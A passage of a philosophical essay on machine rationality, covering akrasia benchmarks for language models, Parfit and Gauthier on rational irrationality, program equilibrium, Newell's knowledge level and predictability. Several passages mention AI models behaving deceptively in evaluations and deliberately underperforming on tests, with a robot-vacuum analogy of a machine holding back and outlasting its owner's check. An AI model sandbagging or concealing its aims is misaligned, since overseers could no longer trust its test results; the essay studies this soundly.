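| Model | Reworded | After irrelevant text | With a temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83–0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94–0.96 |

All three models made mistakes more often when the prompt included a temptation than when it was reworded or included a distraction. In tests across model sizes, larger models made fewer mistakes on prompts with an appeal to what many people say, but they did slightly worse on the negative question.

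Yang calls the benchmark preliminary, coarse and already too easy. A deeper problem is that it can count a change of mind as akrasia, which requires acting against a judgment one still holds. A man who changes his mind about the capital of France because a crowd tells him he is wrong may be a pushover, but he isn't weak-willed, because he has given up his original judgment.

Yang also asked 11 leading models whether scheming is the best course of action, all things considered. All of them said it isn't. Some of the same models had behaved deceptively in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, and Yang interprets this contrast as akrasia, or weakness of will. But a deceptive agent would also condemn scheming if asked, so a hidden aim could explain the contrast equally well.

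*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what is needed, because the model's judgment and action occur in the same reply. The model faces a row of coloured buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own average, and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. In one illustration it has pressed green, blue, orange, red and green again, but never yellow, and red has given the highest reward, 0.5. A *greedy* player would now press red, while a better player would take into account that yellow might give more. The standard method, UCB, adds a bonus for having had few presses to each button's average reward so far, then presses the button with the highest total.

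Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran the game 64 times. In 87 per cent of its replies, the model correctly identified the button with the highest score. Yet even when its calculation was right, it chose the optimal button only 21 per cent of the time and the greedy one 58 per cent of the time, according to their main figure. (Their introduction gives the greedy share as 64 per cent.) By their definitions, the greedy and optimal choices differ only when the highest-scoring button is one the model hasn't tried, so the model repeatedly worked out that it should press a new button and then pressed one it had already tried.

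This is the best evidence of machine akrasia in these studies, though it comes from one family of models that was already behind the leaders in 2025. It also counts as akrasia only if the written calculation is the model's judgment. Andrews cites Yamin and colleagues (2026) as a reason to doubt this. They asked models for probability estimates in decision tasks and found that these stated beliefs didn't fully explain the models' choices. If something other than the stated belief guides the choice, the model may be acting on its real judgment and misreporting it.

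### More time to think

Most of these failures become less common when a model does more reasoning before it answers. Tak and colleagues found this for the four axioms, and Schmied and colleagues found it for the buttons. Schmied and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on its own written reasoning and the rewards that followed. When they raised its reasoning limit from 256 tokens to 512, it did as well as a trained model more than four times its size. Qian and He found that longer reasoning reduced rational value risk, though the gains shrank beyond a certain length. Sampling several answers and choosing one by vote also helped, but changing the randomness of the sampling made little difference.

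There are exceptions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse overall than DeepSeek V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model. All the DeepSeek and OpenAI reasoning models in the table above scored 0 on the illusion of control. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning also made models more easily swayed by emotion. When they told Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person, it stopped gambling, however good the odds, and used its extra reasoning to justify this.

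If a fault disappears when the model has room to write out its reasoning, it was probably a lapse in performance rather than a lack of competence. By the standards of Simon and of Russell and Subramanian, a quick wrong answer might even be the best use of limited computation. But sometimes the extra room lets the model carry out a procedure, such as multiplying payoffs by probabilities, that played no part in its quick answers. In that case, the coherence belongs to the model together with its written working, and the quick answers may not reflect any coherent preferences.

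### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, draw a much stronger conclusion from failures of this sort. Their argument has two premises.

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it isn't rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.
2. Thinkers are by their nature rational.

If both are true, ChatGPT doesn't think. Unlike Searle's argument, this one depends on how a particular system behaves, so it might not apply to better systems.

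The first premise is less secure than it was in 2024. The best models of 2026 can solve research-level problems in mathematics, and a system could hardly produce long, correct proofs repeatedly unless its output were sensitive to what follows from what. But logical sensitivity is only part of responding to evidence. A mathematician can take her premises for granted, while a doctor has to weigh symptoms that suggest different diagnoses. And if a separate program checks thousands of attempted proofs and keeps the one that works, the success is due to both programs.

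Language models have a mixed record of reasoning from uncertain evidence. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) found language models failing to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. They then trained models to imitate a program that applies the rule. Performance improved dramatically, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. So the first premise may be true of a model but much less true of the same network after further training. An argument based on that premise can exclude particular models, but not language models in general.

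The second premise is plausible if "rational" means that reason's standards apply to every thinker. But a thinker can then fail those standards, so ChatGPT's failures don't count against its being one. If "rational" means that every thinker meets the standards, many people wouldn't count as thinkers, since Zhou and colleagues give human scores of 0.21 on the Cognitive Reflection Test and 0.19 on the abstract card task. Stoljar and Zhang need a minimum of responsiveness that confused and biased people still reach and ChatGPT doesn't. There may well be such a minimum, since it would be very hard to describe someone who ignored all evidence about everything as having beliefs. But as models improve, it becomes harder to set a minimum that people reach and models don't.

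Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that the argument fails and leaves open the possibility that language models think without being rational or irrational. They hold that if models think at all, they probably think by *association*. For example, the smell of bread may make someone think of her grandmother's kitchen. She hasn't inferred anything, so it would be odd to call the thought unjustified. A mind that thought only by association would be arational.

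Some of the evidence fits the associative view. Schmied and colleagues gave the smallest Gemma2 model a record of earlier presses that repeated one button many times. The model chose that button up to 96 per cent of the time, whatever its reward, as if repetition alone had prompted the choice. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 per cent of the time. It responded to the rewards, though too greedily. GPT-4o's trouble with the abstract card task also looks associative, but o1's success with both versions doesn't. A defender of the associative view could say that bigger models have subtler associations, but an association that depends only on logical form, not on subject matter, is hard to distinguish from an inference.

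### Which models have beliefs?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether language models have beliefs, which we have to know before we can call a model's contradictory answers irrational. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, but a library can hold contradictory books on the subject without being irrational, because it has no beliefs.

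They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but point out that this isn't enough to make them beliefs. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, but if he believes it, his belief is defective just because it is false. On their view, a state is a belief because truth is its standard of correctness.

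A *pre-trained* model has learned only to predict how texts continue. Its internal states work as they should if they improve those predictions, even if they amount to a simple but false picture of the world. Since truth is not their standard, they aren't beliefs, and norms of coherence for beliefs don't apply to them. If such a model continues one text with "Paris is in France" and another with "Paris is not in France", it may have correctly predicted what two different authors would write.

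Most people use models that have had further training, in which human raters reward good answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that those states can then be beliefs. On this view, a pair of contradictory answers that would be arational in the pre-trained model would be irrational in the model with further training. They also propose a way to infer the strength of a model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Researchers could compare the result with the percentages the model states when asked.

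The weak point is the inference that a model rewarded for truthfulness acquires truth as a standard. Raters reward what seems true to them, so training might equally produce states whose function is to convince. Similarly, the vacuum cleaner discussed earlier was rewarded for dust and may have learned to look for dark floors. Training on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, avoids this problem in those subjects. In other subjects, one could test whether a model drops a convincing claim that turns out to be false and corrects the answers that depended on it, even when its user would be happier not to know. A model that does this is treating truth as the standard.

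### Three readings of one mistake

Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare the puzzle of capable models that behave absurdly with one that social scientists face when they study unfamiliar cultures. An outsider may call a strange practice irrational when he has only misunderstood its purpose. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists have developed, which allow for several kinds of explanation. They think these approaches also help to identify behaviour that is better explained in non-rational terms.

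One of Tak and colleagues' examples shows why interpretation matters. They told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be a frightened human being and asked it to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of saving five lives and a 75 per cent chance of saving three. The gamble saves more lives whatever the outcome. The model calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose to save one. In its written reasoning, it returned several times to what a frightened person would choose. The choice would look like a blunder or a case of akrasia to someone who didn't know about the instruction, but the model may have been playing its part, whether well or badly.

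An observer could excuse any mistake in this way, so researchers need experiments to choose between explanations. At least three explanations are possible for the model that ranked yellow first and pressed red.

| Reading | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrational | The model judged that yellow was best and pressed red anyway | Its rankings usually control its choices, and it withdraws the choice when someone points out the conflict |
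| Arational | The model wrote something in the form of a ranking but made no judgment | Changing the ranking has no effect on the choice, which depends on wording or repetition |
| Lapse in performance | The model can act on its rankings, but something got in the way | The error stops when the experimenter removes an obstacle that she named in advance |

The irrationality and lapse readings are closer to each other than to the arational reading. Both assume that the model is able to do better, and they differ over whether it has an excuse. On the arational reading, the model had no judgment to act against.

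When Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the UCB method. The model could therefore use what it knew about the rewards, which counts against a purely arational reading. Its trouble was specifically with options it hadn't tried, and such a narrow failure looks more like a bias than the result of too little computation. The smallest model in the same family is a better candidate for the arational reading, because it copied whatever appeared most often.

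Researchers could test this more directly by editing the model's written ranking, so that blue comes first instead of yellow, and then letting the model continue. If it still presses red every time, the ranking probably has no effect on its choices. If its choices usually follow the edited ranking and depart from it mainly when the top button is untried, the ranking does guide its choices, and the model has a judgment it can act against. Researchers could repeat the test on the network's internal activity, as others did with the board game Othello, in case the model never writes down its real ranking.

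## Can it be rational to act irrationally?

If a model works out that it should press yellow but presses red, it might be doing so on purpose. Nothing suggests that Gemma2 did so deliberately, but people often perform worse than they could because they benefit from it. For example, a pool player can make money by playing badly at first, missing a few easy shots so that a stranger will bet against him.

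Irrationality can benefit an agent in much the same way, and an agent can use it in three ways. It may only *appear* irrational, like a carpet seller who shouts that he would rather burn his stock than cut the price. It may *make itself* irrational, for example by taking a drug, and then actually reason badly for a while. Or it may still reason well but *choose a bad act as part of a plan*, like someone who keeps a promise to his own disadvantage after getting everything he wanted in return. Philosophers disagree most about this last case.

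### A threat that nobody should believe

Suppose one company has the only cleaning business in a town, and a second is deciding whether to enter the market. If the second company enters, the first can accommodate it by sharing the customers or fight it by starting a price war.

| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| It enters and the incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
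| It enters and the incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

The incumbent would like to deter the entrant by threatening a price war. But once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so a rational incumbent accommodates. An entrant that knows this will enter, because it gets 1 by entering and 0 by staying out. The incumbent therefore gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got if the entrant had thought it irrational enough to fight and stayed out.

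The strategist Daniel Ellsberg used a game of the same form in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture on threats between governments. A victim can resist or comply, and a threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg observes that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or be irrational, so the threatener has to make the victim believe them.

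One solution is for the threatener to give up some of its freedom. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls his idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Similarly, the incumbent could sign a contract to pay 3 to charity if it ever accommodates an entrant. Accommodating would then be worth 1 − 3 = −2, less than fighting. The entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2, and the charity gets nothing. The incumbent is rational throughout, because the contract makes fighting the rational response to entry.

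Schelling also thought that it doesn't always help to be fully rational, or to be thought so. *The Art of Commitment* illustrates this with Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, about anarchists in London. One of them carries explosives everywhere, and the police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up if they tried to arrest him. If they thought he valued his life as most people do, they could dismiss the threat and arrest him.

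### A reputation for fighting

An incumbent that cannot bind itself can still benefit from doubts about its sanity. Let p be the probability, in the entrant's opinion, that the incumbent is a *fighter*, a company that always fights whatever it costs. If a sane incumbent would accommodate, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

Staying out is worth 0, so the entrant stays out if p is more than one half.

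Few entrants would initially think a fighter that likely. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a much smaller doubt can be enough when an incumbent faces a series of entrants. Suppose the incumbent operates in ten towns, and a different company considers entering each one in turn, after seeing what happened in the earlier ones. If everyone knows the incumbent is sane, they know it will accommodate in the tenth town, where it has no later entrants to deter. A fight in the ninth town would therefore achieve nothing, so it will accommodate there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so all ten companies enter and the incumbent gets 10 in total.

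Now suppose that the entrants think there is a 10 per cent chance that the incumbent is a fighter. A sane incumbent can imitate a fighter by fighting every time. A company enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is no more than one half. If a fight follows, Bayes' rule gives

new chance of a fighter = old chance of a fighter ÷ chance of a fight,

so each fight at least doubles the chance that the incumbent is a fighter. It is at least 20 per cent after one fight, 40 per cent after two and 80 per cent after three, and from then on everyone stays out. At worst, the imitator gets −1 in three towns and 2 in the other seven, which comes to 11. With a hundred towns, it would get at least 191, compared with 100 for accommodating everyone.

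The incumbent is rational in the textbook sense, because it is maximising its expected total. Each of these fights looks irrational only when considered on its own, because accommodating would have been worth 2 more in that town. The strategy also depends on people believing that some companies might really fight at a loss out of stubbornness, since otherwise the incumbent would have nothing to imitate.

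American strategists discussed the military version of this idea in the late 1950s. Ellsberg gave a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness", and according to a history on History News Network, he, Schelling and others in their circle analysed and criticised the theory that seeming irrational is advantageous.

### The drug and the robber

Pretending to be irrational doesn't work against someone who can see through it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) returns to a case he had named "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that they cannot help the police. If he doesn't, the robber may kill a child to prove the threat is serious.

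The man has a drug that will make him briefly insane, and he drinks it in front of the robber. Threats and torture are now useless, because he no longer responds to them sensibly. He is also less likely to note down the number of the robber's car. The robber has nothing to gain by staying, so he leaves.

Parfit thinks the man is rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit's two judgments are consistent because taking the drug and burning the manuscripts are different acts, and a person can have an excellent reason to enter a state in which they will act for terrible reasons or for none.

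The case also shows that sometimes even an ideally rational person would have to act irrationally. Not taking the drug would be a serious mistake, but if the man takes it, he will do irrational things until it wears off. An irrational act is therefore not always a sign that the agent reasoned badly beforehand.

### A million dollars for an intention

The man with the drug never has to do anything crazy while he is sane. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that removes this option. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

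Intending to drink sounds easy, since you would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars, but it is hard to see how you could do it. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will make no difference to that. You will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. You know this tonight, so you would be trying to intend something you expect not to do.

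The contract also rules out the obvious tricks for forming the intention. You can't hire a hypnotist to implant it, pay a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or sign away your fortune to a political party you hate on the same condition. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" to yourself doesn't help either.

Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, so people cannot simply command themselves to have one. Those reasons limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. In the toxin puzzle, the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but the best action under the model is itself irrational, so Wapner judges the model useless to a rational player.

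### Can an act inherit the rationality of its plan?

David Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that a rational person would drink the toxin. His argument starts with two farmers. The first farmer's crops will be ripe next week and the second's a week later, and both will do better if they harvest together. But the first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. Once the second farmer has helped him, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing, since he has no reputation to protect. If he is rational in the usual sense, he won't return it. The second farmer knows this and doesn't help him, so they both harvest alone.

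Gauthier concludes that the usual account of rationality is mistaken. If the first farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, he should be able to promise sincerely, and he can do that only if he will have sufficient reason to keep his promise. Gauthier therefore proposes to judge whole courses of action. Roughly, it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had made no commitment.

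The farmer passes this test, because harvesting together is better for him than harvesting alone, even after counting the labour he gives in return. Drinking the toxin passes too, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier adds that it would clearly be worth spending the night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink it would also convince him, and you wouldn't have to spend the night tied up.

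A single threat usually fails the test. If the incumbent threatens a price war and the entrant comes in anyway, fighting gives the incumbent −1, whereas it would have had 1 without the threat. So it is not rational to fight, and an incumbent that knows this cannot make the threat sincerely.

The result can change if the threat belongs to a policy. Gauthier's own example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. Suppose the incumbent in the ten towns has adopted such a policy. Seven companies have stayed out because of it, two have entered and been fought, and now a company enters the tenth town. Fighting it will bring the incumbent's total to 14 − 3 = 11, which is still better than the 10 it would have had without any policy. On Gauthier's view, fighting is therefore rational even though nobody is left to deter. The incumbent in the reputation argument would accommodate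 at this point, because it fights only to influence later entrants.

Gauthier limits such policies. He argues that it is never rational to carry out an *apocalyptic* threat, one that would harm the agent more than the whole policy would benefit them, so a rational agent cannot sincerely make one. He defended nuclear deterrence in 1984 and admits that he failed to recognise this limit then. MacIntosh (2022) says that the 1984 theory allows both promises and threats while the 1994 theory allows only promises. This overstates the change, since Gauthier still allows threats that are part of a worthwhile policy.

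### Parfit's objections

Parfit replies to an earlier version of Gauthier's view, on which an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have. This version implies that the drugged man is rational when he burns his manuscripts, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. Gauthier's 1994 theory seems to escape the objection because it requires only that a person's acts be compatible with what he had to intend earlier, and the man could take the drug without intending to burn anything.

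Parfit's other main example is harder to dismiss. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions from the other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit adds that ignoring threats once saved the second man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut.

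It would plainly be irrational for him to refuse and die. But Gauthier's test for policies compares how the man's life goes under the policy with how it would have gone without it. Without the policy he would have died long ago, so he is better off with it even if following it kills him today. Gauthier's 1994 theory therefore seems to imply that refusing is rational. Parfit replies that even if a disposition saved your life in the past, that is no reason to act on it now when doing so would kill you.

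Parfit also denies that acts must be rational if they follow from a rational policy. The philosopher David Lewis had argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that we cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention or the disposition. The acts are its unwelcome side effects, and we can accept them without approving of them.

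Finally, Parfit says that even if believing that an act is rational benefits someone, this doesn't make the belief true. A demon might reward people for believing that acts are rational only when the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

Gauthier's remaining strong point is that, on the view Parfit defends, rational people can do worse by their own aims *because* they are rational. Gauthier thinks a better theory would avoid this. Parfit replies that any good theory has to accept that irrationality is sometimes rewarded. Parfit is surely right about the coconut case. The farmer case is harder to decide, because many people feel that the farmer has a reason to return the help he received. But the two philosophers agree about what kind of person it is advantageous to be. An engineer building a robot to harvest crops with strangers could follow either of them and build the same robot,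 one that returns help. Gauthier and Parfit would disagree only about whether the robot was acting rationally when it returned help.

### Showing the code

Kavka's scanner is imaginary, but others can inspect a computer program to see what it will do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this fact in 2004 to define a *program equilibrium*. Each player in a game submits a program that chooses the player's move, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

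Suppose two neighbours own robot vacuum cleaners and share a hallway. Each robot can clean half of it. Cleaning one half is worth 2 to each neighbour but uses battery charge worth 3 to the robot's owner. If both robots clean, each owner gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one cleans, its owner gets −1 and the other gets 2. Whatever the neighbour's robot does, each owner is better off by 1 if their own robot stays home, so two rational owners who choose separately will both keep their robots home and leave the hallway dirty.

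Now each owner submits this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, clean. Otherwise, don't clean.*

The texts match, so both robots clean and each owner gets 1. If one owner submits any other program, the texts no longer match, the other robot stays at home, and the owner who switched gets at most 0. So neither owner has a reason to change his program. The robots achieve what Gauthier's farmers wanted by comparing two pieces of text, without a theory of rationality or even a prediction of what the other will do.

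This solution is fragile because one extra space would make the texts differ and leave the hallway dirty. It also works only if the neighbour reads the program that will run and nobody can change it afterwards. An owner who could show one program and install another would be in the same position as the farmer bound for Florida.

Code can also make threats credible. If the incumbent's pricing program contains the line "if anyone enters, fight" and the entrant can read it, the entrant will stay out. The incumbent gets 2 and the line never runs. But the entrant could install a program first, one that enters regardless of the incumbent's program. The incumbent's best response is then to accommodate. If each side installs its program without reading the other's, they get a price war and −1 each. They are then in the same position as the two men with the bomb and the coconut.

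### Breaking the textbook rule

A machine can also benefit from apparently irrational behaviour when nobody is threatening it. In their survey, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe four departures from maximising expected utility that can lead to the best outcome.

| Departure | When it can pay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | Time or computing power is short | Taking the first route home that is good enough |
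| Random behaviour | The machine is still learning, or the best strategy in a game is a random one | Trying an unfamiliar route now and then |
| Not maximising profit | An opponent may be hostile or irrational | Choosing the option with the least bad worst case |
| Human biases | The machine works with people, or its information is very noisy | Comparing options with each other instead of calculating the value of each |

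The entry game illustrates the third row. If an entrant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a fight, entering has an expected value of 0.8. An entrant that looks only at the worst case will stay out, since it could lose 1 by entering and would lose nothing by staying out. It gives up 0.8 on average to avoid that possible loss, which may be sensible if it doesn't trust its estimate of 10 per cent.

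Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish these cases from *perceived* irrationality, in which an observer misjudges an agent because the observer doesn't know its goals or has a different understanding of the game. The sane incumbent that fights is an example of perceived irrationality, because it encourages others to misjudge it.

Whether the four departures are irrational depends on whether we judge single actions or whole programs. A robot that tries a random route may waste charge this evening but save far more over the next year. The robot is irrational if we judge each action separately, but it may be as rational as its hardware allows by Russell and Subramanian's standard, which applies to whole programs.

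More importantly for the question of agency, none of the four requires the machine to know why it departs from the rule. A learning program may draw a random number at each step and pick an action at random one time in twenty. In one study that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe, Goto and colleagues had learning agents make low-value choices with a fixed probability to help them escape from a stable but poor outcome. The researchers supplied the reasoning that justified those choices. A killdeer, a North American plover, leads predators away from its nest by dragging its wing as if it were broken, but evolution could have produced this display without the bird having worked anything out.

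### The clown and the clumsy man

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle compared a clown with a clumsy man. Both trip and tumble, and a single photograph might not show any difference. But the clown trips on purpose, after a lot of rehearsal, at the right moment, where the children can see him and in a way that doesn't hurt. Ryle argued that the clown's skill lies in how he falls and in what he is able and ready to do in other circumstances, not in a second, hidden performance in his head.

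A clown who trips on purpose fails to walk normally but succeeds at clowning. To do this, he has to know what a normal step would be, want the children to laugh, expect a fall to make them laugh, and control his body well enough to fall safely. A clumsy man who trips on a loose paving stone needs none of this. A machine that makes mistakes the way the clown does must be choosing means to an end, which is a large part of what people mean by rational agency. A mistake caused by a worn switch is not evidence that the machine is choosing means to an end.

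Going wrong on purpose therefore does not satisfy the error condition under the strong interpretation, which requires a genuinely practical error. The clown hasn't made one, because he broke a rule of walking in order to do what he had most reason to do. Deliberate error is evidence for rational agency because it shows that the agent can reason from ends to means, not because it shows that the agent can fail to do so.

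The mistakes must also be the machine's own strategy. Turing's machine makes useful mistakes when it gets sums wrong so that an interrogator will take it for a person. But if a programmer simply told it to get one sum in ten wrong, the strategy is the programmer's. It would be the machine's own if the machine had worked out for itself that its perfect arithmetic was giving it away.

In practice it can be very hard to tell deliberate irrationality from the real kind. *Four Types of Madness* (2019), a paper on leaders who benefit from seeming mad, says it is unclear how much of Donald Trump's volatility is strategic and how much is spontaneous, though he has publicly praised unpredictability in foreign policy. A leader who is pretending has good reason to make the pretence look real, and so does a sane company that imitates a fighter.

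Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner leaves a little dust under the sofa every evening. Its brush may be worn. Or its owner may base each day's target on how much dust it collected the day before, and the robot may have worked out that collecting less tonight means an easier target tomorrow. The dust under the sofa looks the same either way, but the owner could find out by fixing the target for a month. A worn brush will still leave dust, whereas a robot that was holding back to get an easier target will no longer have a reason to. She could also check where the dust is. A worn brush would probably leave some in the middle of the room too, while a robot that was holding back would do better to leave it out of sight.

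Researchers have reported that some AI models deliberately underperform in tests when a good score would work against them. Such underperformance is better evidence of means-end reasoning than an ordinary wrong answer, but it makes the models' test results harder to trust. The owner's experiment has the same weakness, because if the robot can work out that she has fixed the target only for a month, and why, it may leave the dust where it is until the month is over.

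## Does rationality make a machine predictable?

An owner who fixes her robot's dust target for a month can predict that if the robot was holding back, it will stop. She doesn't need to read its program, because she can assume that the robot will do whatever serves its goal. People make simpler predictions of this kind every day. Datteri describes an owner who sees her robot vacuum cleaner heading for the kitchen to recharge, remembers that she left a bin in front of the dock, and moves it.

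### Newell's principle

The computer scientist Allen Newell stated the rule behind such predictions in 1981. According to his *principle of rationality*, if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

Engineers can describe the same computer as voltages, as bits or as a program working on symbols. Newell proposed a further level of description above these, the *knowledge level*, which mentions only what the agent knows, what its goals are and what it can do. To predict what a circuit or a program will do, an observer has to work out how its parts affect one another. At the knowledge level, the observer can ignore the parts, because the principle of rationality connects knowledge and goals directly to action.

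This is easier than it sounds, because most of the robot's information is about the house, which its owner can also see. She works out what she would do in the robot's position, with its goal, and expects the robot to do that. She would make the same prediction about a robot from another manufacturer with completely different code.

There is a good case that rationality makes a machine predictable. When its battery runs low, a robot that plans well will be at the dock, whereas one that plans badly could be in many different wrong places.

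### Where the predictions give out

Suppose a round table stands between the robot and its dock, and the routes to the left and right of it are equally long. Newell's principle selects both routes, so the owner can predict that the robot will reach the dock, but not which side of the table it will pass.

Goals can also conflict. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. One hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess knows which is which. She wants him to live but doesn't want to lose him to a rival. She signals a door to him and he opens it, but the story ends without revealing what was behind it. Someone who knew everything she knew and wanted still couldn't tell which door she chose.

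A decision theorist could reply that the princess must have preferred one outcome, and that an observer who knew her preferences could have predicted her choice. Newell thought that accepting this reply meant giving up the original project. If the observer needs a complete list of what the agent would prefer in every situation, she is reading its actions off the list instead of working them out from its goals and its knowledge of the world.

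Real agents also fail to notice much of what follows from what they know, so Newell accepted that his principle is only an approximation. It works well for predicting that a man will find his way to his own bedroom, but badly for predicting whether he will remember a telephone number he has just looked up.

An agent that reasons better than the observer causes a different difficulty. A chess player facing a much stronger machine can predict that she will lose, but not which moves the machine will play. If she could always predict them, she could play such moves herself and would be just as strong. The Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, makes forecasts of this limited kind. For a player rated 400 points above an opponent, it predicts an average score of

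1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) ≈ 0.91

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The formula contains no information about moves. The machine's skill makes the result of the game easier to predict and its moves harder.

Finally, the observer may be wrong about the goal. Suppose that the robot goes straight to the kitchen every evening for a year, and its owner concludes that its goal is a clean kitchen. Its actual goal is to collect as much dust as possible, and the kitchen is usually the dustiest room, so both goals fit what she has seen. When a party leaves the living room dustier than the kitchen, she expects the robot in the kitchen but finds it in the living room. The robot has acted perfectly rationally, and her prediction failed because she had assumed the wrong goal.

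### Matching pennies

In these cases the agent is indifferent to whether anyone can predict it. In some games, being unpredictable is part of playing well.

In *matching pennies*, two players each put down a coin, with either heads or tails showing. One player, the matcher, wins a penny from the other if the coins match and pays a penny if they don't. Suppose that a machine plays against a human matcher and shows heads with probability p. Her average winnings per round are

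- if she plays heads: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- if she plays tails: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

If p is 0.7, she can play heads every time and win an average of 0.4 of a penny per round. She can profit at any value of p except one half, where heads and tails both earn her 0 on average. The machine can therefore protect itself only by showing heads and tails equally often, at random. The same argument applies to her. When both players randomise evenly, neither can do better by changing, so this is the game's equilibrium.

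Now suppose that an observer tries to predict the machine's next coin. However she arrives at her guess, let q be the probability that she guesses heads. She is right with probability

q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½.

Someone who has studied the machine for years and knows its goal, beliefs and strategy will still do no better than someone guessing for the first time. A machine that always shows heads is perfectly predictable, but it loses a penny every round to any opponent who notices.

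Always showing heads is a mistake only against an opponent who can exploit it. Against one who randomises evenly, every strategy breaks even. The equilibrium strategy, randomising evenly, isn't always the best one either. If the matcher always shows heads, a machine that uses this strategy will only break even, while one that always shows tails will win every round and be as predictable as its opponent.

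The limit of one half also assumes that the observer cannot access the source of the randomness. Pineda (2020), in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, recalls Turing's suggestion that a computer could use the digits of π in place of random numbers. The machine might show heads when the next digit is even and tails when it is odd. An opponent who doesn't know this will find no pattern to exploit, but one who knows the rule and the machine's place in the sequence will win every round. Pineda concludes that an ordinary computer's decisions are predetermined. But whether an opponent can predict them depends on what that opponent knows.

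Rationality and predictability can therefore occur in any combination.

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses well | A robot with one shortest route to its dock | A matching-pennies player that randomises evenly |
| Chooses badly | A player that always shows heads to an opponent who has noticed | A robot that knows the shortest route but picks one at random, though it gains nothing by doing so |

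A rational agent also has some control over how predictable it is. The neighbours made themselves easy to predict by showing each other their robots' programs, and they gained from it. The sane company that fought its competitors gained by making them doubt its sanity.

### What the code can tell an engineer

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits how far an engineer can predict a machine by reading its program instead of guessing at its goals and beliefs. Rice proved that if a question is about what a program does, rather than how its code is written, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

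For example, suppose someone claims to have a checker that can tell whether any given program would ever command the robot to go over the edge of the stairs. An engineer could use it as follows.

1. She takes any program whose fate she wants to know, such as one that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stops if it finds one.
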